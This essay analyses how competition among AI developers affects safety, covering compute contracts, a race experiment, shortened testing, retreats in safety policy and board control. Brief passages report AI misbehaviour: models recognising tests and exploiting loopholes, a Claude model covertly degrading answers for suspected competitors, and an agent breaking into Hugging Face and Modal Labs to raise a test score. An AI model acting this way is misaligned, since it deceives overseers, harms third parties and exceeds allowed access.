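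Growth in computing also makes it easier to catch up after a delay. With computing power doubling every six months, a developer that would have needed half its computing for research can start a year late and follow the same research path with an eighth, according to Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). A cap on the share of computing used for research would therefore have to tighten over time to keep the pace of research the same.

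Anthropic (2026) said the $65 billion it raised in May would go towards safety research, more computing and its products. It spent $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026 on computing and infrastructure to develop future models, and $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

Safety researchers need chips too, so more computing doesn't necessarily make AI more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues work out when it would. In their model, α and β measure how fast safety and performance, respectively, improve with computing, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets more powerful. When the competitors are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller.

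Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and the odds are 4 to 1 that a company won't cause a disaster, a probability of 80%. The company then quadruples its computing and divides it in the same proportions as before. This multiplies the odds by 4 to the power (0.5 − 0.5θ). If θ is 2, the odds halve and the probability falls to 67%. If θ is 0.5, the probability rises to 85%. Jensen and colleagues note that researchers know much less about how safety improves with computing than about how performance does, so it isn't clear which case is closer to reality.

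Investment does not always make computing cheaper, because AI developers bid against each other for it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which cost much more than similar computing under its long contracts. This spending and the cost of a donation-matching programme turned an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter into a loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

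### Contracts that last until 2045

Developers can avoid the high price of short-term computing by signing contracts years ahead. Published totals for Anthropic's contracts differ because they cover different dates and agreements. After the first filing in October, Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or up to $750 billion including chip leases. Mowshowitz put the total at about $800 billion. Anthropic's first amended filing, a week later, listed $895.4 billion. The second listed $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

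Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and Anthropic expects the amount due by the end of 2030 to total $451.6 billion. Nearly all the rest falls due from 2031 to 2045. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the computing, but only as they deliver it, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

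Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion. Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, which wouldn't quite cover the first year's bill, let alone staff. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the bill averages about $117 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow to cover that, which is possible for a company whose quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year.

By June 2026, Anthropic's customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, roughly 1% of what the company has promised to its suppliers. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In its filing, the company said it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its commitments, as Kahn reported.

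Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said in an interview that the company would go bankrupt if he bought computing for the growth he expected and that growth came a year late (Ma, February 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). According to EconoTimes, he also said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans for growth near the bottom tenth of what it thinks possible.

These contracts oblige Anthropic to pay for chips, not to do research at any particular speed. It could use the chips to serve more customers. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the company describes its computing as a single pool it can move between uses, and says demand has usually exceeded what it could supply. Slowing capability research could therefore increase revenue at first, but revenue could later fall if rivals kept going and customers left for their better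 models. If all the developers slowed down together, customers would have less reason to leave, so the contracts make it riskier to slow down alone than under a common rule. Even under a common rule, though, revenue might grow more slowly without new models to sell.

More long-term customer contracts would ease this pressure. Anthropic has started offering discounts to large customers that commit to spending a minimum amount over several years. But if customers sign up for years with whichever developer has the best model at the time, being first becomes more valuable.

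### Staff and founders who own shares

At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 1% fall in the share price costs Anthropic's shareholders $15 billion. Some of these shareholders work at the company and may help decide whether to delay a model. An employee with $10 million in shares would lose $1 million if a delay cut the price by 10%. That loss would be immediate, while any benefit to safety would be uncertain and shared with everyone else.

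When people sell their shares also matters. In Gan's model, developers receive their profits at the end of the takeoff period, and only if there has been no catastrophe. An employee who sells shares next year gets the money before anyone knows how that period ends, and so has a stronger reason to want a high price soon than the model assumes. Someone who plans to keep the shares for 20 years has more to lose from a catastrophe.

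The stock market has not always punished delay. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. Its shares opened about 7% higher, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This was one morning's trading, and the delay may not have been the cause. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption with AI, and Amodei published proposals for regulating the industry on the day of the announcement. Investors may also have thought that six weeks was too short to matter. A year's delay would better test whether insiders and investors would accept the cost.

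### How money and products can slow the race

By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by late October and still had $131 billion of it. Its listing and private placement in November brought in about $118 billion more. If the company had no revenue and no costs except its computing contracts, the combined $249 billion would last about two and a half years. Anthropic would keep much of its revenue during a pause in capability research, so it could probably afford to pause longer than six weeks.

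OpenAI is in a weaker financial position. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to press reports summarized in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. It has also struggled to complete its latest funding round. If a slowdown put off investors, OpenAI would feel the effects much sooner.

Having the money to wait doesn't give a company a reason to wait. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's October filing to mean that the company wouldn't slow down on its own, though a month later it announced the six-week delay.

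Products could slow research because both use the same chips. Estimates that Gan cites suggest OpenAI put about three quarters of its spending on computing into research and development in 2024, and about half in 2025. At Anthropic, according to the company's accounts, paying customers accounted for at most 38% of spending on computing in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest includes free users, internal use and safety work as well as capability research, so the share for capability research may not have risen.

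Serving customers can take chips away from research, but customers' payments buy more chips later. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on computing for customers, or almost $7 of revenue for each dollar of that spending. A growing business can devote a smaller share of its computing to research and still do more research than before.

A developer can also get computing for safety research by providing less to its customers. In Gan's second paper, a regulator wants more safety research from a developer that uses 50% of its computing for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, the safety share can rise to 14.8%. This reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. The developer still reaches every level of capability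 on the same date as before, so its rivals don't get ahead.

The developer can do better by focusing on safety early. If it first puts more than a third of its computing into safety and then gradually reduces that share, the probability falls to 51% for the same cost to customers, because what the developer learns at the start makes every later model safer. If the probability began at 25%, the same approach would cut it to 14%.

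Gan finds that when capability research uses more than about 64% of a developer's computing, taking computing from research causes a smaller loss than taking it from customer services, even though slowing research delays better AI for customers. Anthropic may be in this position, since at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 was for something other than paying customers. Cutting services would also reduce Anthropic's revenue, which Gan's model leaves out but which a company with $900.9 billion of commitments could not ignore.

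Wide use of a product may reveal faults while models are still weak enough for the harm to be limited, because millions of people will try things that a company's testers didn't think of. Economists disagree about whether this is a reason to adopt AI faster. Gan cites Joshua Gans, another economist, who found that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, and Acemoglu and Lensman, who found that adoption should be gradual if society learns about the risks over time. A model in use also has more chances to cause harm. In Gan's scenario, half the danger at full speed comes from having models in use and the other half from training stronger ones. Customers also can't find faults in models that a developer uses only for its own research.

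### If the funding collapsed

A collapse would probably force some developers to close or sell to richer companies. Google and Meta could still pay for some research out of their advertising profits, but OpenAI has no comparable business. In Gan's model, going from three developers to two lowers the hurdle from 8.25% to 5.0%. The survivors would also find it harder to pay for new data centres, which would slow them further.

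Investors might cut their estimates of what the survivors will earn. If the common stake fell and nothing else changed, the hurdle would rise, because developers would have less to lose. Halving the stake would raise the hurdle for two developers from 5.0% to about 6.1%. If the stake disappeared, the formula gives a hurdle of 8.0%, still slightly lower than the hurdle for three developers today. On these assumptions, losing a rival lowers the hurdle more than the survivors' weaker finances raise it.

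The result changes if the surviving developers run short of money. A company with a 2% chance of going bankrupt each month has reason to value next month's profits about 2% less. Adding that to Gan's discount rate of 0.25% raises the hurdle for two developers to 9.0%, which is higher than the hurdle for three developers today. The two hurdles would be equal at a discount rate of about 1.9% a month. A moderate fall in funding would be worse if it left all three developers in business but with the same 2% risk of bankruptcy, because the hurdle would rise to 14.25%.

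The data centres would still exist after a collapse, and their owners might rent them out cheaply to recover some of their money. Surviving developers could then buy more computing per dollar than they do now. In Jensen and colleagues' model, this would make AI safer or more dangerous depending on θ, just as cheaper computing would in a boom.

Companies short of money might also cut safety research before product development, since safety research brings in little revenue of its own. In Gan's model, a slowdown that also stopped developers from learning about safety would only prolong the danger.

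## Does competition make people and developers less careful?

Companies in the formal models cut their precautions because the modellers assume they will do whatever gives them the highest payoff. Real people might be more careful or less. To find out, Fernández Domingos and Han paid pairs of strangers to play a simple AI race online between June 2024 and July 2025. They published the results in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

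### A race for £2

Each player took the role of a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. After the fifth round, and after every later one, the game had a 20% chance of ending, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. They also earned a few points in each round:

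| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers ran no risk, and a setback harmed nobody else.

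In a nine-round game, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk is 10%, 27 if it is 60% and 7 if it is 90%. But a player in the 90% group who chooses Unsafe just once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins by half a step, runs a 10% risk of a setback and can expect about 99 points. Players can therefore gain a lot from a small amount of cheating, even when the maximum risk is high.

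Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs. On average, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that players' general liking for risk, measured by which of six gambles they picked, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The 60% and 90% groups differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations.

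The 10% group differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. However, the researchers added this group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

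They then looked for other patterns. The table shows the results of their fullest statistical model as probabilities for a player who would otherwise have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe.

| What changes | Chance of choosing Unsafe | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| The rival chose Unsafe in the last round | 65% | yes |
| The player is one step further behind | 57% | barely (p = 0.048) |
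| The player chose Unsafe in the first round | 55% | no (p < 0.1) |
| The maximum risk is 60% instead of 10% | 47% | no |
| The maximum risk is 90% instead of 10% | 45% | no |
| The player picked a gamble one level riskier | 49% | no |

The paper's title refers to falling behind, but the evidence that this makes people less careful is weak. The effect in the table applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round, and it is no longer significant if the model leaves out players' first-round choices. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. In the simpler models, which average over all these situations, being behind didn't make people less careful.

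The response to a rival's last move is better supported, although its size is uncertain. Another model, planned in advance, allows each pair its own underlying tendency to choose Unsafe. In that model, a rival's Unsafe choice raises the probability of choosing Unsafe from 50% to only 57%, and the effect just misses statistical significance. Some of the larger effect in the table may therefore come from differences between pairs.

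Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't establish that competition made anyone less careful. It does suggest that people in a race watch their rival and tend to copy them, as people do in other repeated games. A company choosing a release date has far more at stake than £2, and it has a board, lawyers and months to think. It may also harm people outside the race, which no player could do, and a half-step lead rarely wins it the whole market.

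### Shorter tests

Evidence about real developers comes mostly from staff, journalists and the companies' own documents. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. It launched GPT-4o in May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. Employees told the *Washington Post* that the safety team had about a week for its main tests before that launch, and that managers had planned the launch party before they knew the results.

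In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time some testers got to examine new models from months to days. People familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and denied cutting corners on GPT-4o. Both explanations could be true. Automation can shorten a test without weakening it, but it doesn't explain why a company would plan a launch before seeing the results.

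Testing models well has also become harder for reasons unrelated to competition. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer might therefore miss a dangerous capability even if it didn't rush.

### Late reports and closed teams

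Developers usually publish a report, called a model card or system card, on a new model's abilities and risks. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the first model card for it about three weeks later, explaining that the March release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a model card in August, after researchers at rival companies had criticised it for releasing the model without one.

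Competition only partly explains these delays. Writing up tests takes little time compared with training a model, so a company that had done the tests could have published the results on release day without falling far behind its competitors. At the time, the companies had made only voluntary promises and faced few consequences for missing one. California has since begun to require frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

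Rivalry seems more directly involved in a safeguard that Anthropic at first concealed from users. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, gave worse answers to users who appeared to be developing a competing frontier system. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* (2026), an essay on Anthropic's plans to go public, recounts that researchers found a description of this in the 319-page system card within hours of the release. About a day later Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, but kept the restriction. The company says it wants to keep developers it trusts less from taking the lead, so it may have seen the restriction as a safety measure, but the restriction would also have protected its business.

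Some companies have closed safety teams. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off the last members of a team that helped product designers apply the company's ethical principles. It had cut the team from about 30 people to seven a few months earlier. At that time, a manager told the team that top executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly, according to a recording obtained by the newsletter *Platformer*. But Microsoft was also cutting 10,000 jobs across the company, and it kept its central Office of Responsible AI. Microsoft may have chosen which jobs to cut based on cost, and the hurry may have made this team easier to give up.

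OpenAI set up its "superalignment" team in July 2023 to find ways to control AI that is smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The company dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He was criticizing the company's focus on products more than pressure from any particular rival. Personal conflict also played a part, since the other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive six months earlier.

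### Rules that depend on rivals

Some developers have said in their safety policies that a rival's behaviour could change their own. In April 2025, OpenAI added to its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

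The companies state their motive in these clauses, so we don't have to guess at it. The clauses are the closest real counterpart to the experiment, in which a rival's Unsafe choice made the next Unsafe choice more likely. But a company that is allowed to relax a safeguard might never do so, and OpenAI's conditions would rule out a response that made matters much worse, if OpenAI judged them honestly.

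### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic's policy has the longest public history of these policies. Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, with stricter precautions at each higher level, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release if its models became more powerful before it had the right precautions in place, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

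Anthropic put this more softly in its announcement, writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". Version 1.0 explicitly states the commitment to pause, so *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* is wrong to conclude that the company never made one. In a later statement, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

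In a footnote to version 1.0, Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make the same risk from its own models acceptable. It could imagine loosening the rules in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause a global catastrophe very soon. Even then, it would loosen them only in consultation with governments.

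Later versions were more flexible. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but a footnote now allowed it to lower those safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic also extended the maximum gap between rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter gap had led its staff to test often instead of thoroughly. It admitted that it had finished its latest round three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 because the new limits were harder to verify, and cut it again to 1.7 a year later.

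In May 2025 Anthropic first used its third level of safeguards. The same month, it removed the requirement that this level's security standard protect models against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from the much larger number of outside users. It didn't mention rivals. Guarding against one's own staff is difficult and slows everyone's work, which explains the change at least as well as competition does.

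On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong case that its models are safe, or if every competitor at the frontier has strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to match them. It doesn't promise to delay if it is in a close race with a rival that lacks strong safety measures.

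In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- Tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for instance, which was too little to prove that they were dangerous and too much to show that they were safe. This made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political mood in the United States had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
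- Some of the precautions might be impossible for one company. RAND had concluded that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

In the policy itself, Anthropic added that if one developer paused alone, the least careful companies would set the industry's pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Only this reason is directly about competition, but the others depend on it. The old policy already required Anthropic to stop if it couldn't tell whether a model was dangerous or couldn't protect it. Anthropic dropped that requirement because of what it expected its rivals to do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions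 to avoid slowing development* also reported. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that it made the decision because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

This was a response to a situation that Anthropic feared and expected, but that it wrote had "not yet arisen". Its argument also assumes that the world would be no safer if one careful developer paused. In Gan's model, the world does become safer when one developer slows down alone, but Gan treats all developers as equally careful, whereas Anthropic believes it is more careful than others. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) accuses overseas companies, including China's Zhipu, of copying the abilities of American models through networks of fake accounts and releasing the results without equally strong safeguards. If true, this would support Anthropic's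 case, but the company has a commercial interest in making the accusation.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* offers another explanation, arguing that a company valued for its growth could no longer keep such a promise. It points out that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the commitment and $380 billion in the month it dropped it. The timing fits, but Anthropic's models, its rivals and the political climate had also changed, so the higher valuation alone is weak evidence that money was the reason.

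People disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken its word. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity, defended the change. He said Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. That describes version 2.0 well, but the exception in version 1.0 was much narrower. One critic recalled in reply that in almost every conversation he had had about the policy, Anthropic employees had called it an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it.

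The *Wall Street Journal* blamed competitive pressure for Anthropic's retreat from its commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz called that explanation oversimplified but not wrong. He reported that some outsiders now saw all such commitments by AI companies as worthless. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, was more sympathetic. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, it accepted that the collective problem was real and noted that Anthropic hadn't weakened any existing protection. It also warned that companies which had copied Anthropic's policy might now copy the retreat.

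Anthropic added some outside checks when it removed the promise. It now has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and independent experts must review the reports in some circumstances. In April 2026 it gave the trust that helps govern the company the power to request these reviews and approve the reviewers, and it stated more clearly that it remained free to pause (Anthropic, 2026). These changes make it easier for outsiders to see what the company is doing, but they don't oblige it to stop.

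### When developers held back

Anthropic finished training an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and, by its own account, held it back partly because it feared starting a race. That fear made Anthropic more careful until OpenAI started a race by releasing ChatGPT in November. Anthropic released Claude the following March.

Other developers have held models back even with rivals close behind. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model that anyone could download, saying it needed more time for safety tests because it could not recall the model once released. It published the model in August. In 2026 Anthropic limited its most capable model, Claude Mythos, to about 200 vetted organisations. On 30 November 2026, the day it announced its training delay, it went further and paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI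 models to improve safety*). No commitment obliged it to make either restriction. Nolan reported that the announcement followed mounting criticism from AI safety researchers, so concern for Anthropic's reputation may have had some influence.

Rivals also copy each other's precautions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first one, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Several companies, including Anthropic in May and OpenAI in July, also added safeguards to new models that year because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic credits its own example for some of this and calls it a "race to the top". Imitation is only part of the explanation, because governments had also pressed companies to write frameworks,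 most of all at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and similar models were reaching similar levels of danger at about the same time.

Outside testing has also grown. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested some models before release since 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published the results. Companies have also met some goals that nobody could have forced them to meet. Anthropic aimed to build, by January 2027, a system that could find weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It finished in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

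Most of these precautions barely affect a developer's position in the race. Developers can work on filters, frameworks and outside tests while they train the next model, and some of these help to sell the product. Competition seems to discourage mainly the precautions that delay a model, because a delay gives rivals time to catch up. Developers have rarely delayed a model for more than a few weeks.

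### What experts expect

Bengio and colleagues note that the pace of AI development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risks, and that most risk management is still voluntary. Their report summarises other research and does not estimate how strong the pressure is.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 for numerical ratings of 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Each expert rated the risks within their own field. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between companies or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

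The experts rated competitive dynamics as one of the most severe risks, with an average of 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They estimated a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, and such a loss is far less extreme than human extinction.

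When the experts assumed that companies and governments would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, their estimate for competitive dynamics fell to 7%. The estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, which both started at about 21%, fell only to 12%. The experts may think races are easier to restrain than the other dangers are to prevent. However, the survey didn't specify these efforts, so one expert may have imagined a binding limit on speed and another a voluntary code.

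These figures are averages of experts' personal judgements. The definition they were given assumed that competition increases the chance of unsafe releases, so their answers estimate how much harm a race might do and aren't separate evidence that racing makes developers careless. In their written comments, though, experts named race pressure and the advantage of moving first as causes of the most severe risks. Saeri and colleagues conclude that voluntary action by developers won't be enough, because a company that slows down bears the losses itself while most of the benefit goes to others.

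## Can a developer with outside investors choose to slow down?

A company's board can order it to slow down. The chief executive normally decides when to train and release a model, but the board can overrule or replace the chief executive. Others can make the board regret ordering a slowdown, and some can replace the board.

| Group | Can it order a delay? | How can it punish one? |
|---|---|---|
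| Directors | Yes | By dismissing a chief executive who delays |
| Founders | Yes, if they run the company or control its board | By voting out directors, if they have the votes |
| Shareholders | Rarely, because they vote on directors and not on models | By selling, suing, electing new directors or refusing to invest more |
| Lenders | No | By charging more for the next loan or refusing it |
| Cloud suppliers | No, though a company can't train a model without chips | By enforcing their contracts, or selling future capacity to rivals |
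| Staff | No | By leaving, or threatening to |

Outside shareholders have little power at several frontier developers. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold most of them at Alphabet, so the other shareholders couldn't force either company to change its pace. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted more unusual governance arrangements, partly so that investors couldn't make them put profit first.

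### What the law asks of directors

Both companies are now public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ...".

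The law doesn't rank the three or assign them weights. Directors may delay a profitable model because they think it is dangerous, or release it because they think the benefits are worth the risk. If they informed themselves properly and had no conflict of interest, a court will uphold their choice as long as a person of sound judgement could have made it. Owning shares in the company isn't by itself a conflict.

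Directors of an ordinary company have a lot of freedom too. They could justify a delay by arguing that a disaster would ruin the company's reputation and future profits. A court would be less likely to side with them if they admitted that the delay would leave shareholders worse off. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the directors of Craigslist, who had defended a measure against eBay, a large shareholder, by appealing to the site's role as a community service. Directors of a public benefit corporation can make that kind of argument openly.

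Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so members of the public who fear a company's models cannot. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the price investors paid in May 2026, 2% of Anthropic was worth about $19 billion. Now that the company is listed, about 24,100 shares would be enough at the $83 offering price that Anthropic (2026) set. The listing has therefore made such a lawsuit much easier to bring, though no easier to win. Shareholders could complain that the company was moving too slowly or recklessly fast.

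The directors must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how the company has promoted its public benefit. They need not hire anyone independent to check the report.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Altman

OpenAI had a stronger arrangement on paper. From 2019 to 2025 its nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit arm, and investors elected none of the directors. In the for-profit's operating agreement, OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and warned them that its mission came before profit.

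On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair of the board, and he resigned as the company's president the same day. Microsoft, the largest investor, heard the news only shortly before the public did.

The investors had no votes. Several of them pressed for Altman's return, and Reuters reported that some were considering suing the board. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take the jobs unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. The threat was credible because Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing and had a licence to much of its technology, so the staff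 could have continued their work there. By the following Wednesday, Altman was set to return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

The staff also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation of OpenAI, and the sale was in doubt while Altman was out. But many employees were loyal to Altman, and the board had barely explained its decision, so the letter doesn't show how much the money mattered.

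According to the *New York Times*, one executive told the directors that letting the company collapse would violate their duties. Helen Toner, one of the four, replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. She may have been legally right, since a nonprofit's directors owe their duty to its purpose. In practice, the board could have let the company collapse but couldn't have run it without the staff.

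The directors weren't trying to slow down AI. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal and concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. A board that delayed one model for a published reason would give its staff much less cause to leave. But it would still need their cooperation, and a rival with money and chips could offer them jobs.

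### OpenAI becomes a public benefit corporation

After Altman's return, investors pushed OpenAI to become a more conventional company and wrote that demand into the terms of their investments. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years. A March 2025 agreement let the Japanese company SoftBank reduce its planned investment from up to $40 billion to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of that year. A company that needs to raise money repeatedly can lose control this way even if its investors never get a vote.

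OpenAI first planned a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and completed the restructuring that October. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company. Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest. The Foundation can still appoint and remove all the company's directors.

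The attorneys general also obtained a promise that the company's directors must consider only its mission, and not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. This goes further than the usual duties of a public benefit corporation. A safety committee at the Foundation can stop the release of a model. It is less clear whether the committee could stop a training run, or stop the company from using a finished model for its own research. Nearly the same people sat on both boards at the time of the restructuring, so the Foundation might not be a very independent check on the company.

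OpenAI has since paused model training. In July 2026, an AI agent trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Modal Labs, a cloud company. Altman said the incident had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic also temporarily changed its pace that summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these changes were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

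### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has divided its shares into five classes, only one of which it sold to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compares the arrangement with that of the New York Times, which the Ochs-Sulzberger family controls through a special class of shares. Anthropic describes the classes on the first page of its October 2026 prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself to potential investors:

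| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public and private investors | Ordinary shareholder matters, one vote per share |
| N | Mostly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| E | Staff other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | Ordinary shareholder matters, with 50.1% of all votes |
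| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of most of the board |

Classes E, F and T carry votes but no right to profits. Staff and founders can own other shares as well.

On ordinary matters, the founders could outvote all outside shareholders combined. Investors therefore couldn't remove the chief executive, Dario Amodei, either for delaying a model or for refusing to delay one. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that this structure could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but that it leaves decisions about safety to a small group.

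The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the main check on that group. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic and to know about AI safety, national security, public policy or social enterprise. They can't order a delay, but they can elect directors who will and can generally remove any who refuse. The founders' 50.1% doesn't count in these elections.

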